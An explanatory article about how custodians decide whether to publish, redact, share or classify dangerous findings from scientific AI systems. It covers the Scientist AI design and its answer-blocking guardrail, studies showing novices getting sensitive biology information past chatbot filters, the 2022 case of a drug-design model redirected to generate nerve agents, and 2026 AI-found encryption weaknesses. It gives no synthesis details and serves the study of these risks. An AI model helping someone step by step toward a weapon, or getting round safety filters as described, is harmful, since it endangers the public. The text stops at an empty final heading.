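# Publishing or classifying hazardous discoveries made by a scientific AI

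## What does it mean to withhold a discovery made by a scientific AI?

Scientists sometimes discover things that would help someone do harm. Physicists faced this problem with nuclear fission and virologists with influenza, and computer security researchers face it whenever they find a flaw in widely used software. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce research results too, and some are dangerous in the same way, such as a toxic molecule or a weakness in a cipher. Whoever controls the system has to decide whether to publish such a result, withhold it, show it to a few people, or give it to a government that can make it secret by law.

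A *scientific oracle* is an AI system that answers scientific questions with predictions and explanations but takes no actions of its own. Its *custodian* is the company, university, state laboratory or other body that controls it and decides what happens to its results. A *finding* is a single result, as distinct from the model that produced it. To withhold a finding is to keep some or all of it from at least some people, temporarily or permanently.

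### An AI that answers but does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system of this type called Scientist AI. They were worried about AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals, because nobody yet knows how to set those goals so that an agent avoids unwanted behaviour. Scientist AI combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both attach probabilities to their output. They suggested using Scientist AI to speed up human research, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

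*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), describes the design in more detail. The predictor estimates how probable a statement is, given its training data and a context. Engineers would first relabel the training text so that an article's claim that a drug works is recorded as "someone claimed this" rather than as a fact. Training would then reward the predictor for explaining the data, and never for what happens after it answers. A system built this way should have no stake in outcomes and so no reason to deceive anyone. This argument depends on assumptions stated in the paper, and the relabelling step is so far a list of requirements without a finished algorithm.

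Even if the system works as intended, people could deliberately use an honest predictor to cause harm. The paper sets this case aside, as does LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement by the nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director. Honesty doesn't prevent such misuse, since a true answer is more useful to a poisoner than a false one. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a mathematical paper on such systems, explains why "only answering" offers limited comfort, because people consult oracles in order to act on the answers, and once someone does, the answer is one of the causes of what happens next. The 2025 proposal contains a worse case, in which a user asks how to build a new weapon, carries out the first step, reports what happened and asks again. The oracle still takes no action, but the user and the oracle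 together work as an agent.

### Who may use the model, what they may ask, and what happens to the answer

Custodians make three decisions that are easily confused, one of which is who may use the model. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers on sensitive topics should reach AI systems only through monitored cloud services that check identities, keep audit records and immediately revoke access for misuse. Custodians can also misuse the model themselves. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", which is why LawZero has paired its research with a governance board.

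Another decision is whether the system should answer a given question. In the 2026 Scientist AI design, a guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent, and blocks the answer when

log-odds(harm | answer) − log-odds(harm | no answer) > α,

where α is a threshold fixed in advance. If answering would double the odds of harm, the left side is ln 2, about 0.69, whether the odds started at one in ten or one in a million. Filters on today's commercial systems are much cruder, and they leak. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little biology experience access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards.

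The remaining decision is what to do with a finding once it exists, including whether to publish or classify it. This decision can arise even when the other two went well. For example, a vetted toxicologist may ask a sensible question about side effects and receive a description of a poison. In 2022, researchers used a drug-design model to look for toxic molecules, and in 2026, AI companies privately disclosed weaknesses in encryption. In both cases, the people running the models held the findings, so no rule about outside users could have settled what to do next. A custodian can cut off access to a model by closing an account or switching the model off, but a finding may fit on one page, and a reader can use it without AI.

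Access to a scientific AI and publication of its findings are separate decisions, and a developer can allow one while restricting the other. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes *The AI Scientist*, a system that produces whole research papers. Its developers maintain an open-source repository that includes released papers, but they decided in advance to withdraw every AI-generated submission after peer review, regardless of the reviews. They did not want to set a precedent before scientists had agreed on norms for automated research, and hazard played no part in the decision.

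### What makes a finding hazardous

The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He excludes false information, though it can also do harm. Three of his types of information hazard matter most for scientific findings.

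A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the code to a burglar alarm. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. Someone who learns only that a popular bicycle lock opens without its key may work out how, and Bostrom notes that merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to information, even if it is already public. Anyone walking down a street can see which houses are empty in August, but a newsletter that lists them makes them easier for a burglar to find. Similarly, a respected institution that says which method of attack worries it most shortens attackers' search through the many possible methods.

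Most hazardous findings are also *dual-use*, meaning they can be used for both good and harm. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of gene therapy, where the knowledge used to engineer a treatment may also be used to engineer a pathogen. A custodian can therefore rarely remove the harm and keep all of the good. Knowing that a finding is dual-use also does little to help the custodian decide what to do with it, because a great deal of ordinary biology would fit that description.

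*Uplift* is the more discriminating measure. It is how much a finding raises an attacker's chance of success over what is already available:

uplift = P(success | finding) − P(success | what is already available).

A deadly recipe provides almost no uplift if it is already in every textbook. Zhang and colleagues measured something close to uplift from access to language models. Novices worked on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest, either with language models or with the internet alone. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat the experts, who had worked without AI.

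These problems were solved at a computer, and a correct answer is several steps away from a working weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds substantial uncertainty about the effect on real-world risk, because weapons production faces material barriers and uplift studies are hard to run. Tomašev and colleagues go further, writing that general language models add only marginal biological risk over an internet search. But the studies they cite for this claim date from 2023 and 2024, before the models that Zhang's participants used, so the newer experiment deserves more weight on the narrower question of knowledge.

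Ratios like 4.16 need careful interpretation. If an attacker's chance of success rises from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, it has quadrupled, but the attacker will still almost certainly fail. Whether that increase is tolerable depends on how many attackers there are and how much harm one success would do. AI companies have not set a number either. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares their wording for chemical and biological weapons, and both Anthropic and OpenAI refer to "significant" help or uplift to people with some technical background. Anthropic has conceded that if its threshold for novel weapons is read literally, many models already give significant help.

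### The options

A custodian with a hazardous finding has roughly seven choices, which run from most to least open.

1. *Full publication* releases the finding together with its method. Everyone can check it and prepare against it, and the custodian gives up all control over who else reads it.
2. *Delayed publication* releases the same material after a set time, or after some event such as a repair. It protects people while a defence is in preparation, at the price of leaving everyone else uninformed, and it fails if someone leaks or rediscovers the finding first.
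3. *Redaction* cuts the dangerous details and publishes the rest. General understanding survives, but other scientists can no longer repeat the work exactly.
4. *A warning without the method* tells the world that a danger exists. Defenders can start to prepare, though they have to take the claim on trust and attackers learn where to look.
5. *Disclosure to vetted people* puts the full finding in front of those who can check it or build a defence. It gives up equal access, and each new recipient is another possible leak.
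6. *Classification* is secrecy that a government imposes and backs with legal penalties. It gives recipients a strong reason to keep quiet, and it sacrifices outside scrutiny along with much of the custodian's own say over later release.
7. *Deletion* destroys the record. Nobody can steal what no longer exists, but defenders lose it too, and the same question put to the same oracle may bring it back.

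Deleting a discovery also doesn't prevent another custodian's machine from making it again. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) remarks that building one oracle is presumably evidence that more could exist.

Custodians can combine these choices. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out a four-step ladder for AI safety research: public release, public release with redactions, sharing with vetted outsiders, and delayed release. On the last step, researchers immediately disclose the restriction and the reason for it, which combines a delay with a warning. A review committee with at least one independent member must sign each restriction, describe who might misuse the material, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. The ladder does not include classification or deletion.

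Redaction is already common practice in computer science. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how marketers can manipulate the sources that AI search engines cite, reports its measurements but withholds the templates for generating the manipulative content. One of its reasons for this approach concerns uplift, since would-be manipulators can already buy the know-how. United States policy on fundamental research has left less room for such compromises. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, under a 1985 presidential directive results were either open or classified, and redaction was available only if the government invoked export controls.

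How well a partial option works depends on the type of hazard. Redaction removes data but leaves the idea in place, and a warning deliberately spreads the idea. An adversary who notices that something is being concealed may also infer that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Navaie holds that researchers can publish the existence and basic rationale of a restriction without defeating it. That seems right for a data hazard, but when most of the danger lies in the idea, even a short public entry could reveal too much.

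### Two presumptions

Scientists have traditionally treated openness as the default. *Dual dual-use research of concern* (Satyanarayana, 2011) quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, as saying that keeping secrets attacks "the very root of what science is" and defeats its purpose. Openness also has practical benefits. An honest oracle can still be wrong, because its estimates depend on its data and computing power, and a secret finding has few readers who might notice the error, so a false alarm could shape policy for years. Defenders also cannot prepare against a threat they have never heard of. Bostrom adds the political argument that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He also argues, drawing on his own catalogue, that norms of truthful reporting are fragile and that convenient exceptions may wear them down.

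The opposing presumption favours withholding, because a custodian who withholds a finding can still publish it later but cannot recall it once it is published. Tomašev and colleagues argue that AI strengthens this case, because systems that generate knowledge quickly could spread dangerous information irreversibly, and the balance between attack and defence may not favour openness, particularly for biological risks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of automated research, recommends proportionate controls on the release of "exceptionally dangerous procedural information", which would leave most findings unrestricted.

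The argument from irreversibility is correct that published copies cannot be recalled, but if people die because a delay held up a defence, that is irreversible too. Waiting also keeps the choice open only while the secret holds. If another laboratory's oracle produces the same finding next month, the custodian has gained only a month. The case for openness depends on an unstated condition, that defenders can act on what they read at least as fast as attackers can.

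Bostrom sets out both responses and does not choose between them. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, come closer to proposing a test. They suggest estimating how much the information would help good and bad actors, then disclosing it in whatever way most disadvantages the bad actors relative to the good. If a manufacturer can repair a software flaw in a week, this test favours telling the manufacturer now and the public soon after. It weighs against publishing a method for making a pathogen that has no vaccine, because publication would help attackers at once and leave defenders with years of work.

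## What was withheld when a drug-design AI generated toxic molecules?

When a small drug company's software produced a long list of poisons, many of which nobody had ever made, the company had to weigh how much publishing would help attackers against how much it would help defenders. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described the case in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, a March 2022 commentary in Nature Machine Intelligence.

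Ekins runs the company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for treatments for rare diseases, and Urbina was one of its senior scientists. The organisers of a Swiss conference series, Spiez CONVERGENCE, had invited the company to explain how someone might misuse its technology. Switzerland started the series in 2014 to follow how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*.

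The company's software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them with models that predict their effects. Normally a molecule scores well if it should act on the disease and badly if it looks toxic. For the conference, Urbina changed the scoring to favor toxicity and left the software running overnight on a 2015 Mac. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that it produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules, some of which the models rated more toxic than VX. Rosenzweig (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons*, quotes the commentary's remark that the training data had not contained these nerve agents.

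MegaSyn is a much narrower system than Scientist AI, but both only propose and predict, and people decide what to do with the output.

### What the company published and what it kept

The commentary outlined the experiment, gave the number of molecules generated and reported that they included known weapons. It also included a chart of predicted toxicity. The company withheld the list of molecules and some technical details. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins says that he and his colleagues were already careful about what they shared, and that the journal and its reviewers then asked them to redact much of what remained, even though the data and software were widely available.

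The company brought in two of the four authors, Lentzos and Invernizzi, who specialized in dual-use research, to help write the commentary. The editors and reviewers gave input over several rounds, and Ekins thinks the journal probably took outside advice as well. The process took months. The journal then published the commentary early by mistake, and the authors learned from blogs that it was out.

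The researchers also had less to withhold because they made none of the molecules, tested nothing, and did not examine whether anyone could make the new ones. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop there, because they had no reason to go further once they could show that the threat was plausible.

Ekins and Urbina considered deleting the list. In Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), they say they encrypted it instead and kept it on a computer with no internet connection. After publication they briefed officials from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council, who asked whether the list was secure and then whether they could have it. Ekins refused, and the officials accepted his answer. He also turned down scientists who wrote to ask for it. He worried that chemists would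 pick out the easiest molecules to make and then make them.

The company therefore published a warning with details redacted, and chose not to share those details with vetted people or hand them to a government. Ekins himself decided against giving them to a government, with little to guide him. Urbina told Chemistry World that the team had looked for guidelines on the ethical use of machine learning in chemistry and found none.

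The authors' recommendations would not have filled that gap, because they don't cover what a company should do with a list of toxic molecules it already has. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) lists their proposals for discussion at scientific conferences, statements of wider impact in funding applications, better ethical training for students, and a hotline for reporting anyone who develops toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. They also wanted developers to offer models through an application programming interface (API), which lets users send requests to a model without holding a copy of it. Scientific American adds a proposal to put users on a waiting list while someone checks their credentials.

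### How dangerous was the list?

Nobody knows how many of the new molecules are as toxic as predicted. Urbina conceded to Chemistry World that the list must contain false positives, though he thought there was a real possibility that it included a molecule more potent than VX. The search also produced known weapons, which reassured the team that it had reached the right area of chemistry. This is weaker evidence that the new molecules are deadlier than the known ones, which could only be settled by measuring their toxicity.

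Picking the highest-scoring of the 40,000 candidates makes this problem worse, because the model tends to overestimate the toxicity of those molecules. Suppose that half the variance in the predictions reflects real differences and half is random error, and that both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the model rates a molecule as 100 times as toxic as the average candidate, the best guess is that it is only about 10 times as toxic. The even split is made up for illustration, because MegaSyn's error can't be measured on molecules that haven't been made.

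Laboratory tests would have reduced the uncertainty but also made the finding more dangerous. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* considers a similar case, in which a researcher finds on a computer that a dangerous genetic sequence could get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. It advises against confirming this with real biology, because a working demonstration may add to the information hazard, and suggests leaving any such test to professional threat assessors working under security classification. If the same advice holds for chemistry, Ekins could have had the list checked safely only by giving it to the kind of institution he had turned down.

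Making a compound is a separate obstacle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons of mass destruction at George Mason University, told Radiolab that scientists who tried to make existing agents more harmful had very often failed, even when the changes were small. She compared the list to ingredients for cakes that only an exceptional chef could bake, and found the commentary "a little bit too alarmist".

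von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, gives the most detailed criticism. He points out that no model can reliably judge whether a molecule is practical to make, and that toxicity is only one of the properties a weapon needs. He also sees little demand for new nerve agents when the old ones are lethal enough. Rosenzweig, a former United States homeland security official, disagrees about production. He accepts that it is not trivial, but argues that drug companies routinely turn designs into compounds and that poisons should be no harder to make than medicines.

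Rosenzweig's comparison shows that a well-equipped company can manage the step, but it may still be difficult. Von Csefalvay notes that many promising drugs have failed because nobody could make them affordably at scale. His scepticism seems well founded for a small group without a laboratory. A state with weapons chemists could probably overcome the obstacle, but it would have the least need for someone else's list.

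These objections may weaken as models improve. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes biological models that increasingly predict results that once required animal experiments. A list of untested predictions becomes more useful to an attacker as the predictions become more accurate.

### The list, the method and the idea

The company had three things it could withhold: the list, the technical method, and the idea that a drug-design program can be turned around to look for poisons. It published the idea, published part of the method and kept the list. The effect of keeping the list depends on what it would have added for someone who had already read the commentary:

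uplift of the list = P(success | idea and list) − P(success | idea alone).

The list would have made almost no difference to someone who cannot make unfamiliar compounds, because that person would be very unlikely to succeed with or without it. Someone who can make them and can also run a drug-design program could produce a similar list with a little preparation and a night of computing. The list would have most helped a skilled chemist who could not run such a program. Such chemists existed in 2022, though AI coding assistants have probably reduced their number since.

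The redacted details fall somewhere in between. They would have saved a capable reader some trial and error, but von Csefalvay thought a specialist could repurpose existing models within hours.

Most of the uplift therefore lay in the idea, if it was new to anyone who could use it. Critics doubted that it was new. Von Csefalvay wrote that practically everyone in computational drug design knows that a program built to reduce toxicity can be made to increase it. Shahar Avin, a risk researcher at Cambridge, told Chemistry World that the result surprised him less than how much it shocked the drug discovery community. Yet Ekins and Urbina worked in this field, and the possibility had never occurred to them until the invitation arrived. Urbina said they then saw it within five minutes. An idea can go unnoticed for years even if it is obvious to anyone who asks the right question, and announcing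 such an idea is itself a risk. Ekins seems to have understood this, since he told Radiolab that it was bad enough to have published an article telling people how to do it.

A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, also attributes the danger to how easily the software can be redirected rather than to the toxicity of the particular molecules. On this view, the company released the more hazardous part of its finding and withheld the less hazardous part. It could hardly have avoided this, because the ease of redirection was what it wanted to warn people about.

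Withholding the list still had some value, because it denied a shortcut to the small group of chemists who would have benefited and prevented people from searching the list for the molecule that was easiest to make. But it gave no protection against anyone prepared to repeat the experiment.

Withholding the molecules also hurt defenders, though how much is uncertain. Ekins feared that doctors and investigators would be unable to recognise or treat poisoning by a molecule nobody had heard of. Von Csefalvay replied that existing antidotes should work equally well against new nerve agents, and that an unfamiliar structure would not necessarily escape detection. If he is right, defenders lost little, but some of them evidently want lists like the one withheld. *Developing AI-powered chemical language models to predict novel toxic compounds* (2025), a notice reposted on a blog, describes a University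 of Alberta project to predict new toxic compounds and build a reference library for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. The library is meant to help the OPCW identify both known and unknown agents.

### How the field responded

Newspapers and magazines covered the warning, the White House asked for a briefing, and Lentzos hoped the research would lead to policy. Critics of the experiment mostly objected to basing policy on it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation premature until someone showed that the technology could readily lead to weapons. Von Csefalvay feared that alarming headlines would produce rules that hindered honest chemists without stopping a determined state. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist who writes on scientific ethics, doubted that even deadlier compounds would make a qualitative difference, but he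 supported the call for more ethical training. Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Research Is Dual Use* argued that training and good intentions were not enough, and that governance had to take account of the social settings in which scientists work.

The OPCW later took up AI more formally through a temporary working group, which began its mandate on 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group's topics included the risks and indicators of misuse (OPCW, 2026).

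### What developers withhold now

Ekins wrote shortly after publication that his company had not licensed MegaSyn to anyone and used it for clients only under its own close control. That restricts access to MegaSyn, but others could still build something similar from publicly available data and software.

Biological design models vary widely in how open they are. Google DeepMind restricts AlphaProteo, its protein-design system, to selected researchers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while other tools are free to download. The report cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, or about one in seven of all the highest-performing tools. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

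When developers of open models withhold something, it is often training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, built Evo 2, a model that predicts and generates DNA sequences. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* announced that the team was sharing the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), code and training data. The team had left out from that data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* explains that this was done to reduce potential misuse. NVIDIA lists the same exclusion for the earlier Evo model.

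Developers have a technical reason to act before release. A chatbot can decline a request, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that biological models do not represent a user's intent and cannot refuse. Protection therefore has to come from outside the model, through control of its data, weights or users.

Unlike Ekins's strategy, removing data aims to stop a hazardous finding from arising at all. MegaSyn generated VX even though its training data contained no nerve agents, which gives some reason to doubt that removing data will always work. Leaving out viruses may be more effective than leaving out poisons, because a viral genome is far more complicated than a small molecule. Even so, GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters adversaries but does not block them outright.

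Developers also make these choices separately. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends a shared process for deciding which biological data are most open to misuse, and narrow restrictions that leave the vast majority of the data easily accessible. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would govern certain biological data the way hospitals and researchers already handle sensitive health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

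Like Ekins, some researchers who study biological threats withhold results. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* reports that an expert panel assessed several scenarios for biological weapons, but omits the results as potential information hazards. The developers of *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI agents assess biosecurity risks, published two paired examples and restricted access to the full set of 107 evaluations. They describe this as accepted practice in biosecurity research.

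## What happened when AI companies found weaknesses in encryption?

In late 2026, AI companies went to the United States government on their own initiative after their models found weaknesses in encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure. Ekins, by contrast, had refused to give the White House his list of toxic molecules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released one set of findings two weeks after showing them to outside experts. Another set remains secret, though officials have announced that it exists. News coverage often treated the two sets as one.

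### The encryption involved

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret over an open line, and lets software makers sign updates so that others can check their origin. Each user publishes one key and keeps a related one private. The security depends on a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to undo. In RSA, one of the most widely used methods, an attacker would have to work out which large prime numbers were multiplied together, as Zeteo's *Is AI About to Break Encryption?* explains. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem of the same kind. A large enough quantum computer could solve both, so cryptographers have developed *post-quantum* methods, which run on ordinary computers but should resist quantum ones. A leading family is *lattice-based*. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and in hundreds of dimensions it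 is very hard to find, for example, the grid point nearest to a given position. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardized two lattice-based methods, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

Governments were already moving organisations from the old methods to the new ones. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, says the order moved the whole deadline from 2035 to 2030. The first account is probably right, since it is more detailed and explains where both dates come from. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends similar dates, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten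 post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

| Deadline | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | US national security systems | New purchases must use quantum-resistant methods |
| 2028 | UK organisations | Find out where they use vulnerable encryption and draw up a plan |
| 2030 | US federal agencies | Move key exchange on high-value and high-impact systems |
| 2031 | US federal agencies | Move digital signatures on the same systems |
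| 2031 | UK organisations | Finish the highest-priority work |
| 2035 | Both countries | Finish everything |

### What Anthropic published

The first published AI results came in July and were attacks on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. The reduced version has fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher, and an attack on it doesn't break full AES. Cryptographers routinely publish such attacks to measure the full cipher's safety margin.

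Anthropic's next results concerned the new standards themselves. It shared the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November, and it also gave drafts to the US government. It released four papers on 30 November. The cryptographers, who by then called themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published their own assessment the same day.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) identifies the main result as a quantum algorithm for attacking certain problems on *module lattices*, the type behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These lattices consist of blocks with a regular internal structure. The structure makes the encryption efficient, but it also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. If the number of blocks stays fixed and each block has size n, the time the attack needs grows roughly as

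n^(c · log n),

where c is a constant. Cryptographers had expected the difficulty to grow exponentially, roughly as 2^(an) for some constant a. Doubling n from 256 to 512 would double the exponent of an exponential cost. In the new attack, the exponent is proportional to the square of log n, which rises from 64 to 81 (using logarithms to base 2), or by about 27%. Larger blocks would therefore add much less protection than anyone had thought.

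This formula describes how the required computation grows, and the amount required at the sizes people actually use is enormous. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against the smallest versions of the two standards. It called the scale "galactic". Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still far beyond practical reach. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding blocks while n stays at 256, so the slower growth does not apply to them directly. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gave the 2^1000 figure as a number of quantum bits, the basic units of a quantum computer, but CIRG was counting operations.

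Some of the results were reassuring. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Other results in the papers strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG also distinguished the new algorithm from recent attacks that build on an OpenAI result in complexity theory. Those attacks run on ordinary computers and are only slightly faster than exponential time.

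Experts disagreed more about the future than about the present. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more". Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin worried that technology would eventually make the weakness exploitable, given how fast AI is advancing in mathematics. CIRG expected the attack to improve soon but did not know whether the improvements would make the real standards easier to break. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

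These papers give attackers almost no help today, because the older attacks need less computation and still don't work in practice. Defenders, however, could act on them. CIRG advised organisations to choose the highest security level they can support, to combine methods that rest on different mathematics, and to design systems so that engineers can quickly replace one method with another. It also urged NIST to standardise more alternatives. The papers do carry an idea hazard, since anyone can learn from them that the structure is exploitable and try to improve the attack. But the people best placed to improve it include the cryptographers who would replace the standards, and they benefit from an early start because a replacement takes years.

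### Rumours before the papers

Researchers heard about the results before the papers were published, after a workshop on lattices at MIT in mid-November. Over the weekend before publication, according to NPR, many people who had attended the workshop appeared online as members of an incident review group, with no clear explanation of the incident. By then, social media users were speculating that an AI company had broken RSA. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) describes further speculation that AI might soon settle P versus NP, a 55-year-old problem in computer science whose solution could upend cryptography.

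The rumours had some basis in real events. AI had helped to factor RSA-260 and RSA-896, two numbers of the kind RSA uses. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* points out that both are smaller than the numbers in RSA-2048, the widely used version, and that the work relied on brute force and revealed no new flaw. It adds that users could switch to longer keys if brute force ever became able to break RSA-2048.

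Anthropic's published papers concerned only lattices, so NPR and Privacy International both wrote on 1 December that the fears about RSA were unfounded. The next day, the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption that people were already using.

### What the companies and officials withheld

The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American government communications and spies on foreign ones, made two announcements on 2 December. In the one it issued alone, it said that AI companies had privately disclosed recent discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, a significant threat, and told operators of the most sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods.

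The NSA issued the other, calmer announcement jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). The three agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The two announcements don't contradict each other, because a threat can be serious without being immediate. But an engineer who read only one of them could easily misjudge how urgent the problem was.

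In technical guidance, the NSA also told operators to find and remove several methods it does not approve for government use. Some of these methods are used to secure websites, sign software or protect cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin note that the agency did not claim that anyone had broken them. The NSA accepted larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap, and left the lattice-based standards in place.

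Late that evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly backed the government's advice and called for the move "as soon as possible". Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said it was acting on "new information", as WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reported. Prince went further than the officials, saying his company knew something important that it could not yet fully explain, according to Denar.mk's *Американските разузнавачи и AI гигантите издадоа итно предупредување*, a Macedonian summary of reporting by the Guardian and Reuters. Asked what was at risk, he said people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves was vulnerable. He also said the researchers had acted responsibly and that there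 was still time before any techniques became public.

British officials confirmed the warning on 3 December. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, referred to a threat to "certain forms of cryptographic systems currently in use" and told organisations with valuable data or critical systems to keep to the 2031 date. His chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that organisations should meet the deadlines "because of the new discovery". In his earlier response to Anthropic's papers, Whitehouse had only advised organisations to continue on the existing timetable.

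Otto linked the NSA's push to Anthropic's papers, but the NSA did not say publicly whether they were connected. The better evidence points to a separate discovery. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that such a discovery was behind the push, and the Journal's report appears in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Anthropic's papers also slightly lowered confidence in lattice-based standards, so it would be odd for the NSA to respond to them by hurrying everyone onto those standards.

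### Reports that the NSA asked for a pause

On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and keep any further work within a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, summarises this report and a similar one in the Financial Times. According to these reports, OpenAI had already sealed off its cryptography research internally, and the NSA had spent months using AI to test encryption standards and kept the results secret. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the NSA made the request weeks earlier, before the rumours about RSA began, and relays that nobody had broken RSA-2048.

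The New York Times attributed its account to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Neither the NSA nor the two companies had confirmed or denied the request by 4 December, so the claims about the pause and the reassurance about RSA-2048 rest only on press reports.

If the account is accurate, the NSA wanted to control whether new findings were made, as well as who saw existing ones. The reports describe a request, and whether the government could have issued an order is a legal question. The request would also have conflicted with CIRG's, which urged AI companies to tell cryptographers what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Failed attacks are useful evidence that an encryption method is secure, but a small team working with an intelligence agency would have little reason to publish them.

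### What remains unknown

The public does not know which method is weak, which companies found the weakness or how much computing an attack would take. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, lists several discoveries that would fit the announcements. Someone may have found a new way to solve the problem behind RSA or elliptic curves, which would be fairly serious if it worked efficiently on ordinary computers. Or they may have found a more efficient quantum attack or a better way to correct errors in quantum computers. Either would reduce the size of the quantum computer an attacker needs, but the attacker would still have to wait for someone to build it. Postlethwaite saw no public information that made any of these discoveries more likely than the others.

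The possibilities differ greatly in urgency. A practical attack that runs on ordinary computers could put banks and messaging services at risk as soon as it leaked. An improvement in quantum error correction might bring forward by a few years a danger that governments had already planned for. Prince's remark about RSA and elliptic curves doesn't show which kind of discovery was made, since any of them could affect both.

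### Should they have said more?

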